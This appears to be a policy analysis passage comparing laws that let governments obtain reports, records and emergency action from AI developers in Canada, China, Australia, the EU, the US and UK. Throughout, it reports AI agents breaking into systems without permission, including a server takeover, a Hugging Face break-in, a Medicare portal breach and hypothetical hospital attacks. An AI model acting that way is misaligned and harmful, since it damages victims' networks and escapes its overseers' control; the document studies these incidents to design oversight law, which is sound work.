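A duty to report would also lead to police reports about many harmless people. O'Leary writes that ChatGPT has "hundreds of millions of users". This example assumes 500 million users, of whom 500, or one in a million, will attempt a serious attack this year. A detector flags 90% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then read each flagged account and report 90% of the flagged attackers and 1% of the other flagged users to the police. All the rates are invented for illustration, and they probably overstate the detector's accuracy.

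| Stage | Attackers | Other people | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 500 | 499,999,500 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 500 × 0.9 = 450 | 499,999,500 × 0.001 ≈ 500,000 | 450 ÷ 500,450 ≈ 0.09% |
| Passed on by reviewers | 450 × 0.9 = 405 | 500,000 × 0.01 = 5,000 | 405 ÷ 5,405 ≈ 7.5% |

If the company sent every flagged account to the police, about 1,100 referrals would be wrong for each correct one. For half of these referrals to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless person in a million. Human review would reduce the errors to about 12 wrong referrals for each correct one. The true result could be worse, because reviewers read the same words as the detector and may make the same mistakes. If there were ten times as many attackers, about 45% of the reviewed referrals would be correct.

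These results are a much stronger reason to reject automatic referrals than reviewed ones. Suppose 3% of the users live in Canada. Automatic referrals would give the Canadian police about 15,000 names a year, or 41 a day, which is too many to investigate properly. Reviewed referrals would give them about 160 a year, a number they could manage, and 12 of those would concern real attackers. A one-in-13 chance of stopping a serious attack would justify a careful check of police records and perhaps a conversation, but not an armed raid.

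### Privacy and a narrow duty

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argues that a duty to report users would encourage companies to watch them more closely. He fears that low standards for reporting would lead police to investigate innocent people, and that the same rule would presumably extend to emails, text messages and stored documents. He would instead make companies publish their standards for referring users to police and the number of users they report. Emily Laidlaw, a cybersecurity law specialist at the University of Calgary, thinks Canada could pass a reporting law but calls reporting every suspicion "just not workable" (The Canadian Press, *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple*, 2026).

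The false-alarm calculation supports both of them on low thresholds. People in distress may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it could lead to a police visit, and some of them have nobody else to talk to. But Geist's objection is weaker once an employee has read a conversation and concluded that the user may kill someone, because the company has already intruded on the user's privacy and silence would protect only what is left of it. Publishing the standards would let the public criticise bad ones, but it would not have obliged OpenAI to contact the police in June 2025.

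A narrow duty is therefore justified. It should apply when a trained reviewer has read the conversation and reasonably believes that the user poses a serious threat to someone's life. It should not require an imminent attack or a named victim, because a law that copied OpenAI's old standard would let the company make the same decision again. If managers overrule a reviewer who recommends a referral, they should have to record their reasons. Companies that already scan conversations should also be required to have a person read the most serious alerts, because otherwise they could escape the duty by abolishing human review.

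The report should go to a specialist unit that can compare it with other information before sending officers to anyone's home. It should contain the user's identity and the relevant passages, and the police should need a warrant for the rest of the chat history except in an emergency. The law should protect companies that report in good faith and, equally, those that decide not to report after a careful review. A company that risks a lawsuit for every attacker it misses will be tempted to send the police all 15,000 names.

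## China's duty to assist the authorities

Chinese law requires companies that run computer networks to assist the police and the state security agencies at any time, so officials do not have to show an emergency. If the Tumbler Ridge shooting had happened in China, the police could have demanded the shooter's conversations on the first day.

### The duty in the Cybersecurity Law

China's Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in 2017, requires network operators to give "technical support and assistance" to public security and state security agencies when those agencies lawfully protect national security or investigate crimes. A network operator is anyone who owns or manages a network or provides network services. This includes any AI developer that hosts a model in China, as well as every bank and hospital that runs its own network. China's legislature amended the law in October 2025, effective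 January 2026, but did not change this duty, as the translation of the amending decision in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025) shows. The duty is now Article 30 in *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's CSET.

The article does not define technical support. In the hospital case, the police could plausibly use the article to identify the customer, get the agent's logs, have an engineer explain them and close the account. American officials would need several laws to do all of this. The article also sets no limit on how much work officials can ask for. Apple could argue in 2016 that writing software to unlock an iPhone was an unreasonable burden, but a Chinese company would have to base that argument on some other law.

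A company that refuses to help first receives an order to comply. If it still refuses, or if the case is serious, officials can fine it 50,000 to 500,000 yuan and the responsible managers up to 100,000 yuan, according to *国家安全保障に係る主要な法制度* (2026), a translation by JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency. The company's maximum fine is about $74,000, which a large developer could easily afford.

The law also gives the authorities emergency powers. After an incident, they must make network operators take technical and other "necessary measures" to stop the harm from spreading, which could probably include suspending a model. This power does not depend on any sign that the company has broken the law, unlike the European Commission's interim measures. Officials at provincial level or above can also summon the head of a company whose network poses a significant risk, and the company must then make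 the changes they require. Only restrictions on communications across a whole region need approval from the State Council, China's cabinet.

To prepare for emergencies, every operator must name someone responsible for cybersecurity, have an emergency plan and keep relevant network logs for at least six months. Operators of critical infrastructure must also hold regular drills. Six months of logs would have been enough in the RubyGems case. But a network log may show only which computers communicated, and the law does not expressly require a developer to keep an agent's prompts or written reasoning.

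### Rules written for AI providers

The Cybersecurity Law applies to AI developers only because they run networks. The 2025 amendments added an article on AI that commits the state to supporting research and strengthening safety supervision, but it does not require developers to report or assist.

China has rules specifically for AI providers, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA, 2023), which took effect in August 2023. They cover anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, whatever the size of the company or the model. Article 19 requires a provider to cooperate when officials inspect its service. The provider must explain where its training data came from, how workers labelled the data and how its algorithms work, and must give inspectors whatever technical help and data they need. The duty to supply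 other data might help officials find out which hospitals an agent had entered, which they could not learn from an explanation of training data.

Article 14 is more useful during an attack. A provider that discovers a user doing something illegal must respond, with measures that range from a warning to ending the service, then keep the records and report to the authorities. The article sets no threshold of deaths or damage, so it would cover the hospital's attacker at once. It less clearly applies if an agent misunderstood a harmless job, because the user would have done nothing illegal. The police could still ask for help under the Cybersecurity Law while they investigated whether anyone had committed a crime.

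The Interim Measures exclude companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so they would not cover an unreleased research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The Cybersecurity Law would still cover the model's developer, because the law's duties apply to any company that runs a network, whether or not it releases a model. Chinese officials could therefore avoid the European argument over whether the law applies to testing before release.

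### Incident reports within hours

Since 1 November 2025, network operators have also had to report serious cyber incidents within hours. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which wrote the rules, argues in Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025) that early reports help officials contain the damage, and cites mandatory reporting in the EU, Australia and elsewhere.

The deadline depends on who is reporting. If the incident affects critical infrastructure, the operator has one hour to tell the police and the agency that protects its industry. Central government bodies have two hours, and all other operators, including most AI developers, have four. For the two highest grades of incident, a provincial cyberspace office then has one hour to tell the national agency, and an agency responsible for critical infrastructure has half an hour. The national agency should therefore hear of a major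 incident at an AI company within about five hours of the company noticing it.

An annex sorts incidents into four grades. *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (Yang, 2025) lists the criteria, and meeting any one can be enough to put an incident in a grade. The table gives three of the criteria.

| Grade | Failure of critical infrastructure | People whose data leaked | Direct economic loss |
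|---|---|---|---|
| Particularly major | Over 6 hours, or main functions disrupted for 24 | 100 million | Over 100 million yuan (about $15 million) |
| Major | Over 1 hour, or main functions disrupted for over 3 | Over 10 million | Over 20 million yuan (about $3 million) |
| Significant | Over 10 minutes, or main functions disrupted for over 30 | Over 1 million | Over 5 million yuan (about $740,000) |
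| General | Anything less serious | Anything less serious | Anything less serious |

The duty to report applies to incidents classed as "significant" or above. Yang advises cautious companies to report general incidents too, since the rules do not expressly exempt these incidents, but the official website has no option for reporting them.

The first report needs only the basic facts about the organisation, the incident, its effects and the response so far. An operator that cannot yet explain the cause can send that part later. The official form allows 72 hours after the first report, although the translation in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* gives 24. A full report should also include possible attackers, the route they took, the help the company wants and how it has preserved the evidence. Including the request for help is a good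 idea because it makes the report the start of a response. A final analysis is due within 30 days after the incident ends. Companies can report by hotline (12387), website, email, fax or WeChat.

A company that causes serious harm by reporting late, incompletely or falsely faces heavier penalties. One that took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, reduced the damage and reported on time may escape punishment. Officials decide whether to grant this exemption, so a company cannot be sure of it when deciding how candid to be.

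These rules require much faster reporting than California's, but they probably would not have led to a report of the best warning in July, the server takeover of 5 July. An incident counts only if it harmed a network or its data and had a bad effect on the country, society or the economy. There is no sign that the takeover cost OpenAI anything near 5 million yuan, so a Chinese developer in that position could reasonably have classed it as "general". The Cybersecurity Law separately requires the provider of a network product to report security flaws in it. The maker of the server's software might therefore have filed a report, but the report would have described a software flaw and might not have mentioned the agents.

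The rules also seem to put the reporting duty on the organisation whose network was harmed. If the hospital's records system is critical infrastructure, the hospital would have an hour to report once the system's main functions had been down for half an hour. The developer of the attacking agent would have to tell the police about a suspected crime, but might not have to file a four-hour report of its own.

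| Rule | Why it covers an AI developer | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to assist police and state security | It runs a network | Any lawful national security work or criminal investigation |
| Incident reports | It runs a network | Harm graded "significant" or worse |
| Duty to explain data and algorithms | It offers generative AI to the mainland public | An official inspection |
| Duty to stop and report illegal use | It offers generative AI to the mainland public | The provider discovers the use |

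### Speed without much outside control

A general duty to assist saves a lot of time once officials know which company to call. They do not have to decide whether an attack meets the definition of a critical safety incident, estimate the risk of mass deaths or find that the developer has broken a rule. A developer cannot refuse to help by arguing that its own model has hurt nobody. But the duty would not have helped officials identify OpenAI as the company to call on 5 July.

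Police can obtain a government critic's conversations just as quickly. The Cybersecurity Law forbids users to incite subversion or harm the nation's reputation, and "national security" is broad enough to cover both. Article 30 does not mention a warrant, written reasons, a time limit, an appeal or notice to the user. Its only safeguard is that the agencies must be acting lawfully, though other Chinese laws may restrict a particular investigation.

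The Cybersecurity Law requires officials to keep personal information and trade secrets confidential, and cyberspace officials may use what they learn in protecting cybersecurity only for that purpose. The second rule probably does not apply to records the police collect under Article 30 for a criminal case. Officials who break either rule face discipline from within the government, which is a weak check if their superiors wanted the information.

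Outsiders know very little about how officials use the duty. *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (金, 2026), a news report on the amended law, describes a Beijing company whose app had secretly recorded which other apps its users installed and removed. Officials warned and fined the company for collecting too much data, not for failing to assist them. By early December 2026, apparently no case had been published of a company being punished for refusing to assist the police or for reporting an incident late under the new rules. Perhaps companies nearly always comply, or perhaps officials settle these matters privately. OpenAI publishes how many emergency requests it receives and how many it grants, but neither the Cybersecurity Law nor the Interim Measures requires companies to publish such figures.

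Foreign customers have some reason to be wary. Geopolitechs reports that American businesses have criticised the Cybersecurity Law's vague rules on storing data in China and sending it abroad. Apple built a data centre in Guizhou to comply with the rules. These complaints are about where data is kept, so they are only indirect evidence of distrust of the duty to assist. However, officials can reach records much more easily when a company has to keep them in the country. A foreign hospital that sent its patients' details to a model hosted in China would risk the police reading them without its knowledge. It could avoid this by running a downloadable Chinese model on its own machines, but would then lose most of the developer's help in an emergency.

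### Laws in preparation

Two draft laws may soon widen the duty in China. In January 2026 the Ministry of Public Security published a draft cybercrime law that would require internet, telephone and banking companies to give the police technical assistance and decrypt data. Companies would also have to monitor users constantly and report things as loosely defined as AI-generated "rumours". The police would then receive reports about many harmless people, for the reasons given in the false-alarm calculation above. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) accepts that parts of the draft deal with real crimes such as fraud, but objects to its vague purposes and the lack of meaningful oversight. A draft law against online bullying, released in July, would add more duties to cooperate with the government, according to Conventus Law (2026). Apparently, neither draft had become law by early December.

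China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system (ifeng, *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*, 2026). This may not lead to a single AI law. The government put a draft AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then replaced it in 2025 with more general wording (Caixin Global, 2025). New legislation could usefully require developers to report a loss of control before it causes damage, which the current incident rules mostly do not.

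### The incident channel with the United States

Chinese officials have much less power over a developer abroad. Since January 2026, overseas parties have been liable for any activity that endangers China's cybersecurity (Zhang 2026, Library of Congress). The old provision covered only attacks on critical infrastructure that had grave consequences. Officials can also freeze a foreign company's assets after grave harm, but a freeze would not give them the company's logs while its AI agents were still inside a Chinese hospital's systems. To get the logs, they would need help from the company's home government.

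In September 2026 the United States proposed that it and China warn each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Days later, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced that they would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for such incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their almost identical statements. The governments also created a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November.

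Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, has said the channel should let either government quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it, which incidents it would cover or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen later that month. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

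In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche compares the channel to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He warns that without shared criteria for a warning, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The July breach makes this fear realistic, because the victim could not tell whose agents had broken in. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might well have suspected the American government.

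It would help if each government promised to warn the other when an AI agent from its own country has taken control of computers in the other country and the developer has not contained it. The warning would need to identify the servers involved, state whether the agent was still active and name someone at the developer who could answer questions. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, because the two governments distrust each other. Server addresses would mostly meet that test, and a victim could use them to block the agent.

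Each government can share through the channel only what it knows. The Chinese government can require quick reports of serious harm to networks in China, but it might not hear about a Chinese developer's agent that had harmed only a network abroad. The United States has no general law requiring AI developers to report incidents to federal officials, so if OpenAI's agents had entered a Chinese network in July, the American government might have learned of it from the Chinese government.

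## Cyber incident law for critical infrastructure

Australian law provides for every stage of an emergency, from a company's first report to government specialists working on the company's own computers. Unlike China's duty to assist, which applies at any time, Australia's strongest powers apply only to serious incidents and lapse within 20 days unless a minister renews them. The *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* covers 11 sectors, including energy, water, communications, transport and health care. It normally treats any hospital with a general intensive care unit as critical, so the hospital in the earlier example would probably qualify.

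### Reports within 12 or 72 hours

In Australia, the organisation responsible for a critical asset must report a cyber incident within 12 hours of becoming aware that the incident has materially disrupted an essential service. The deadline is 72 hours if the effect is smaller, such as the copying of confidential data, or if an attack is imminent and likely to affect the asset. By default, the organisation reports to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency.

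The report can be a phone call, which sensibly lets the people fighting an attack warn the government before they write anything down. A written record must follow within 84 hours of an urgent call, or 48 hours of a less urgent one. The law protects an organisation that reports in good faith, and its contractors, from claims for damages.

The maximum fine for failing to report is 50 penalty units, each worth A$330 in 2025. A company generally faces five times the stated maximum, so its fine could reach A$82,500, which is a small sum for a large company.

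In the hospital example, the hospital would have to call ASD within 12 hours of noticing that the attack had disrupted its services. The developer of the attacking agent would not have to report anything, because the duty falls on whoever is responsible for the damaged asset. ASD would learn of the disruption quickly but might not find out whose model was involved.

### Directions to hand over information or act

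The Secretary, who heads the Department of Home Affairs, can then ask the Minister for Home Affairs to authorise emergency powers. The minister must be satisfied that an incident affects a critical asset, or is likely to, and that there is a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security. The minister must also conclude that no existing regulatory system could provide a practical and effective response. If the incident relates to a declared national emergency, the minister does not have to find a risk of serious harm.

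Officials do not have to show that any company broke a rule, which makes the test much better suited to an emergency than the EU's test for interim measures. But an attack on one hospital might not meet the test, because it could endanger patients without threatening the stability of the whole country.

| | Information-gathering direction | Action direction | Intervention request |
|---|---|---|---|
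| What it does | Requires a company to hand over information | Requires a company to do something or stop doing it | Asks ASD to do the work on the company's systems |
| Who must approve | Minister | Minister | Minister, Prime Minister and Defence Minister |
| Must the company be unwilling or unable to respond? | No | Yes | Yes, and an action direction must be inadequate |
| Legal protection | Courts cannot use the answers against the company in most cases | No damages for obeying in good faith | No damages for helping ASD in good faith |
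| Maximum penalty, before the multiplier for companies | 150 penalty units | Two years in prison, 120 penalty units, or both | 150 penalty units for refusing access or help |

All three measures must be proportionate and technically feasible. Before authorising an action direction, the minister must consider how it would affect the company's activities and the asset. The company normally gets 24 hours to comment on a draft, but the minister can skip this step if the delay would defeat the purpose. The minister can give the authorisation by phone and put it in writing within 48 hours, so officials could act on the night of an attack.

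An authorisation lasts at most 20 days, and the minister must revoke it earlier if officials no longer need it. The minister can issue a new one on the same terms after considering how many have already been issued. The Act sets no limit on renewals, so a suspension could continue for a long time without a judge's decision.

The minister can issue an action direction only if the company is "unwilling or unable" to take all reasonable steps to respond. This test is a useful safeguard for a company that is already handling the incident properly, and the AI Kill Switch Act lacks it. The test would cause trouble if the company and the government disagreed about what was reasonable. A developer might suspend the attacker's account and insist that this was enough, while officials wanted the developer to stop the model. The minister would decide who was right, probably before anyone knew whether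 the attacker had a second account.

Under the Act, a company cannot refuse an information-gathering direction on the ground that its answer might incriminate it, but the government generally cannot use that answer as evidence against the company. This protection resembles the limited safe harbour suggested earlier for the EU. The Act does not stop prosecutors from using other records to prove a failure that the answer revealed.

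The penalties are less well designed. At the 2025 rate, the maximum fine for a company is about A$250,000 for refusing to provide information, but about A$200,000 for disobeying an order to act.

### When ASD steps in

An intervention request lets ASD step in and act on the company's computers itself. ASD may analyse them, install software, copy or delete data, change how a machine works, and disconnect it from the network or take it away. It is not allowed to counterattack those responsible for the incident. If the company refuses to open its business premises, ASD's staff can enter anyway, and the police can use reasonable force against property but not against people.

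ASD must remove any equipment it connected when that equipment is no longer needed. It must report to ministers within three months on what it did and how well that worked. The Secretary must describe every direction and request to a parliamentary committee. The government owes compensation if it takes property on unjust terms, but this may not cover ordinary lost sales.

When the government proposed these powers in 2020, technology companies including Microsoft and Amazon Web Services objected. They argued that officials who did not know a company's systems could make an incident worse, and they wanted clearer triggers and a proper way to appeal. The government replied that it would intervene only as a last resort. A parliamentary committee recommended passing the emergency powers ahead of the rest of the bill, and the powers became law in December 2021.

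The companies' objection about expertise was reasonable. The Act requires the minister to be satisfied that the work is technically feasible, but does not require an independent engineer to agree. The objection is stronger for AI developers, whose systems for running frontier models are complicated and largely secret. Perez doubts that regulators can step in at all when AI agents are involved. ASD could probably copy logs or disconnect a server safely, but altering the software that runs a model would be much riskier. A step-in power over AI developers should therefore cover only the simpler tasks.

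The complaint about appeals is also partly justified. The law firm Lander & Rogers notes that companies cannot challenge these decisions under Australia's main judicial review statute. They can still ask a court to enforce the constitutional limits on ministers' decisions, but this route is narrower. Ordinary review could safely begin within days, as with the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders.

No use of the step-in power appears to have become public by early December 2026. The government must give Parliament a yearly count of authorisations, but revealing the details of one can be a crime. Outsiders can therefore infer little from the lack of public cases about whether ASD's help would work. Companies may also cooperate because they know ASD could step in, which would make the power useful even if nobody ever invoked it.

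The Act also provides for preparation, but only for assets that the minister has declared systems of national significance. The Secretary can require the organisations responsible for these assets to write response plans, run drills while officials watch, and install software that sends technical information to ASD.

### The 2024 extension

Until 2024 these powers covered only cyber incidents. The Australian Government's amending Act (2024) extended the two kinds of direction, but not the step-in power, to incidents of any kind, such as a flood or physical sabotage. In its impact analysis for the reforms, the Australian Government (2024) still aimed for an "agile, industry-led response". The amended law also lets the minister order one company to give personal information to another, if the minister responsible for privacy agrees. For example, the minister could order a company that had lost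 customers' details to share information with banks so that they can watch for fraud.

The extension could matter for AI because the definition of a cyber incident assumes a human attacker. The definition covers unauthorised access to data or interference with computers, and access is unauthorised when a "person" is not entitled to cause it. If a customer tells an agent to attack a hospital, the customer is that person. If the agent gains access because it misunderstood a harmless task, a lawyer could argue that nobody caused the access in the required sense. A court might instead find that the company running the agent caused it. Since 2024, officials have not needed to settle this argument before issuing a direction, but it could still delay a report or an ASD intervention. Parliament could fix this by adding access by automated systems to the definition.

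### Whether the Act covers AI developers and data centres

The Act does not mention AI developers, but it covers "data storage or processing" services. These could plausibly include a hosted model, since customers pay to have their data processed on the provider's computers. An asset used to provide these services counts as critical only if it mainly serves governments or critical infrastructure operators and handles their important data, and the provider knows this. A data centre built for Australian government agencies could easily qualify, but a general-purpose model used by millions of other people probably would not, even if many hospitals used it.

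Emergency directions can cover more assets than the reporting duty does. Once an incident affects a critical asset, the minister can also authorise directions about other assets that relate to one of the 11 sectors. A hosted model sold in Australia may be such an asset. The minister could then authorise a direction requiring its developer to suspend the account attacking the hospital, even though the model itself was not critical infrastructure.

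The Act applies outside Australia and covers foreign corporations. Assets located abroad cannot be critical infrastructure under the normal rules, but this exclusion does not expressly apply to the wider group of sector assets. There is therefore a reasonable argument that the minister could give an American developer a direction about servers in the United States. The developer could answer that those servers are not part of the Australian economy. No published case appears to have settled the point. If the developer had few assets in Australia, the government might also need an American court's help to enforce a penalty.

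### The health portal breach

The government probably could not have used these powers on OpenAI after one of its agents entered Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal on 18 June 2026. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files. The federal government ran the portal, and the Act excludes federal government assets unless the minister specifically includes them. The minister can do this in secret, but is unlikely to have done so for a statistics site. A breach of such a site also probably would not meet the test of serious national harm.

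A similar breach at a private hospital network would remove the first obstacle, but OpenAI could still argue that a model in training or testing is not a service sold to Australians. Officials could point to OpenAI's commercial products, but those did not carry out the attack.

OpenAI says it found the activity in mid-August. It emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare payments, on 10 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They read it on 11 September, told ASD on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details a week after that. If the Act's 72-hour rule had applied from when they read the email, the report to ASD would have been about a day late.

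A duty on the victim to report could have shortened only the last few days of this delay. Most of the avoidable delay came between OpenAI's discovery and its email, when Services Australia did not know it had anything to report. Australia should require a developer to tell ASD directly when it learns that its model has entered an Australian system without permission. The duty should cover government systems and models still in testing.

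### Proposals to cover AI

An official review had raised the subject four months before the breach. The *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (Slay, 2026) drew on 50 public submissions, a survey with 89 respondents and meetings with more than 600 people. Most respondents thought the Act was not equipped for emerging threats such as AI-enabled attacks and dependence on AI services abroad. Those consulted broadly agreed that the Act should cover AI services and the largest cloud providers.

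Slay more cautiously recommended that Home Affairs lead a study of how AI affects the Act. The review also suggested examining whether incident reports should cover offshore operations and all types of outage. Covering offshore operations would be particularly useful for AI, because an agent running in one country can easily break into computers in another. Adding "AI services" to the list of sectors would not solve the problem if developers still had to report only damage to their own systems.

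The Department of Home Affairs' *Consultation on proposed amendments to the Ministerial Directions Powers* separately proposes a power to restrict risky suppliers. The minister could order operators of critical infrastructure to disable, isolate or stop using a specified product. This could remove a dangerous model from Australian hospitals without any order to its foreign developer, but it would not stop an outside attacker from using the same model against those hospitals.

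Data centre, cloud and telecommunications companies warned that such orders could interrupt essential services and cause the companies to breach contracts. The Department of Home Affairs replied that the minister would have to consider these effects and the available alternatives. Companies could get time to make the change, and those that obeyed in good faith would have legal protection. These safeguards are sensible when equipment is being replaced over several months, but a hospital that depended on a suspended AI model would need a backup the same day.

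### The EU's NIS2 Directive

Other governments have copied parts of the Australian sequence or developed similar rules, but few go as far as step-in.

| | Australia | EU (NIS2) | United States (CIRCIA) | UK bill, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 12 or 72 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 after a ransom payment | 24 hours |
| Follow-up | Written record of a phone call | Fuller report at 72 hours, final report a month later | Update when important facts change | Fuller report at 72 hours |
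| Orders to act | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Step-in | Yes | Not in the directive | No | No |

The NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires essential and important organisations to report significant incidents. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of one, they must send a warning that states whether they suspect a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. Within 72 hours, they must add an initial assessment of its severity and any technical signs that could help others recognise the attack. An incident counts as significant if it is "capable of" causing severe disruption, so the duty can apply before that disruption occurs.

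NIS2 also requires the authority to respond, if possible within 24 hours of the warning, and to advise the organisation if it asks. Most AI incident laws don't place this duty on authorities, although a developer or hospital would have more reason to report quickly if it expected useful help. National regulators can inspect essential organisations and give them binding instructions to prevent or remedy an incident.

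The directive covers cloud providers and data centres, including foreign cloud providers that serve the EU, but does not list AI developers as a category. A developer that hosts its own model might count as a cloud provider, but the definition concerns flexible access to shared computing resources, which is not quite the same as selling answers from a model. The AI Act's separate reporting duty partly fills this gap.

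### The American reporting rule

The United States passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but its reporting duties won't apply until a final rule takes effect. Companies will then have to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA, the federal cyber agency, missed its legal deadline for the rule. It sent the final version to the White House on 1 October, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026).

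The CIRCIA rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*) and apparently still was in early December. Meanwhile, CISA expanded its incident reporting form to collect more detail about attackers' methods. This should help investigators, but only if companies choose to report.

CISA's 2024 proposal would have covered most companies in critical sectors that were too large to count as small businesses, probably including large AI developers as information technology companies. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) explained that the final scope was still uncertain in September. Even a covered developer would mainly have to report damage to its own systems. The server takeover at OpenAI on 5 July might qualify if the loss of control was substantial, but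 Hugging Face would be the more obvious company to report the later break-in.

CISA can ask for information if it believes a company has failed to report, and can issue a subpoena if the company does not answer adequately within 72 hours. This process helps establish what happened but is too slow to stop an agent overnight. CIRCIA does not let CISA order a shutdown or take over the work.

### The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

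The UK bill is partly a response to attacks on suppliers. In 2024, a ransomware attack hit Synnovis, a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals. The attack led the National Health Service to postpone more than 11,000 outpatient appointments and procedures, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience Policy Statement*. The government introduced the bill in November 2025, and the House of Commons was examining it in early 2026.

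As introduced, the bill would extend the UK's cyber rules to data centres with a computing load of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company uses the centre only for its own business. A frontier developer's private data centre in Britain could easily exceed ten megawatts. Regulators could also designate critical suppliers, which might include a developer if hospitals rely on its model. They could not designate a developer merely because someone had used its model to attack a hospital.

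Ministers could direct a regulated company to act if a cyber incident or threat endangered national security, provided the order was necessary and proportionate. A company that defied the order could be fined up to £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A large AI developer would take that far more seriously than Australia's fines. But the power covers only regulated companies, so a minister might be able to direct the operator of the data centre running a model and not the developer that knows how to stop it safely.

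## Emergency orders to electricity and telephone companies

Since 1935, American law has let federal officials order a power company to keep generating electricity in an emergency. Most proposals for emergency powers over AI would only let officials stop a model, but officials may also need the power to keep one running if hospitals come to depend on it. Recent disputes over coal plants suggest that officials can easily overuse such a power.

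### Two federal powers over the grid

The Energy Department now holds the emergency powers in Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. During a war, or when the department determines that an emergency exists, it can order companies to generate or deliver electricity and to connect their lines to one another. It can do so without notice or a hearing. The emergency can be caused by a sudden rise in demand, by a shortage of electricity, generating plants, fuel or water, or by "other causes".

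Congress added section 215A in 2015 to deal with solar storms and attacks on the grid. The president must identify a "grid security emergency" in writing. The Energy Secretary can then order whatever measures the Secretary judges necessary to protect or restore the grid, under procedures that the Department of Energy (2018) published. Apparently, no president has declared such an emergency.

| | Section 202(c) | Section 215A |
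|---|---|---|
| Trigger | War, or an emergency in electricity supply | A cyberattack, electromagnetic pulse, solar storm or physical attack that disrupts the grid, or the imminent danger of one |
| Who declares it | The Energy Department | The president |
| Duration | 90 days if the order may conflict with environmental law, otherwise no fixed limit | 15 days |
| Renewal | Up to 90 days at a time, after consulting an environmental agency | Up to 15 days at a time, each with a new written directive from the president |
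| Costs | The companies agree on payment, or federal regulators set it | Regulators arrange repayment of substantial, prudent costs that a company cannot recover through its prices |
| Legal protection | No environmental liability for steps needed to obey | The same, plus protection under the Federal Power Act, but not for gross negligence |

A company that obeys a section 202(c) order keeps its legal protection even if a court later sets the order aside. An AI law should copy this rule, because a developer cannot wait for a judge to decide whether an order is valid while an attack continues. Section 215A also requires the government, where practicable, to give key company staff temporary access to classified information about the emergency. Such access would be just as useful to an AI developer, since an intelligence agency might know which servers an attacker was using.

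Section 215A might already cover some AI companies. An order can apply to any "user" of critical electric infrastructure, which could include a data centre that runs a frontier model. The Secretary could then order the data centre to cut its demand during an attack on the grid. But the cyber part of the definition of an emergency requires a "malicious act". If an AI agent disrupted the grid because it had misunderstood a harmless task, lawyers could argue that nobody had acted maliciously. Australia's definition of a cyber incident has much the same problem.

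The Federal Power Act also requires regulators to make utilities report any shortage they anticipate that would affect their wholesale customers, and file plans for dealing with shortages. California's AI law, by contrast, often lets a developer wait until someone is hurt before reporting.

### How the coal orders stretched "emergency"

On 23 May 2025, the Department of Energy used section 202(c) to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan open, eight days before it was due to close. Its owner, Consumers Energy, had spent several years planning the closure, and Michigan's regulator and the regional grid operator had approved the plan to replace the plant's electricity. According to its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2025), the department found that parts of the Midwest faced an emergency because of a shortage of electricity and generating plants.

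The department has kept renewing the order. The seventh, issued in November 2026, would keep the plant open until 12 February 2027, more than 20 months after its planned closure. The department has also used the power for coal plants in Washington state, Indiana and Colorado, according to the law firm Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026). On 30 November the department issued an order for a coal unit in Florida.

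These orders are expensive. Consumers Energy says it has spent more than $300 million keeping Campbell open (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). Environmental groups put the cost at more than $600,000 a day (Daly, 2026, *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*). Over the roughly 530 days between the planned closure and the seventh order, that comes to about $320 million, which is close to the company's figure. The Sierra Club, one of those groups, estimates that orders for fossil fuel plants in six states have cost electricity customers more than $600 million.

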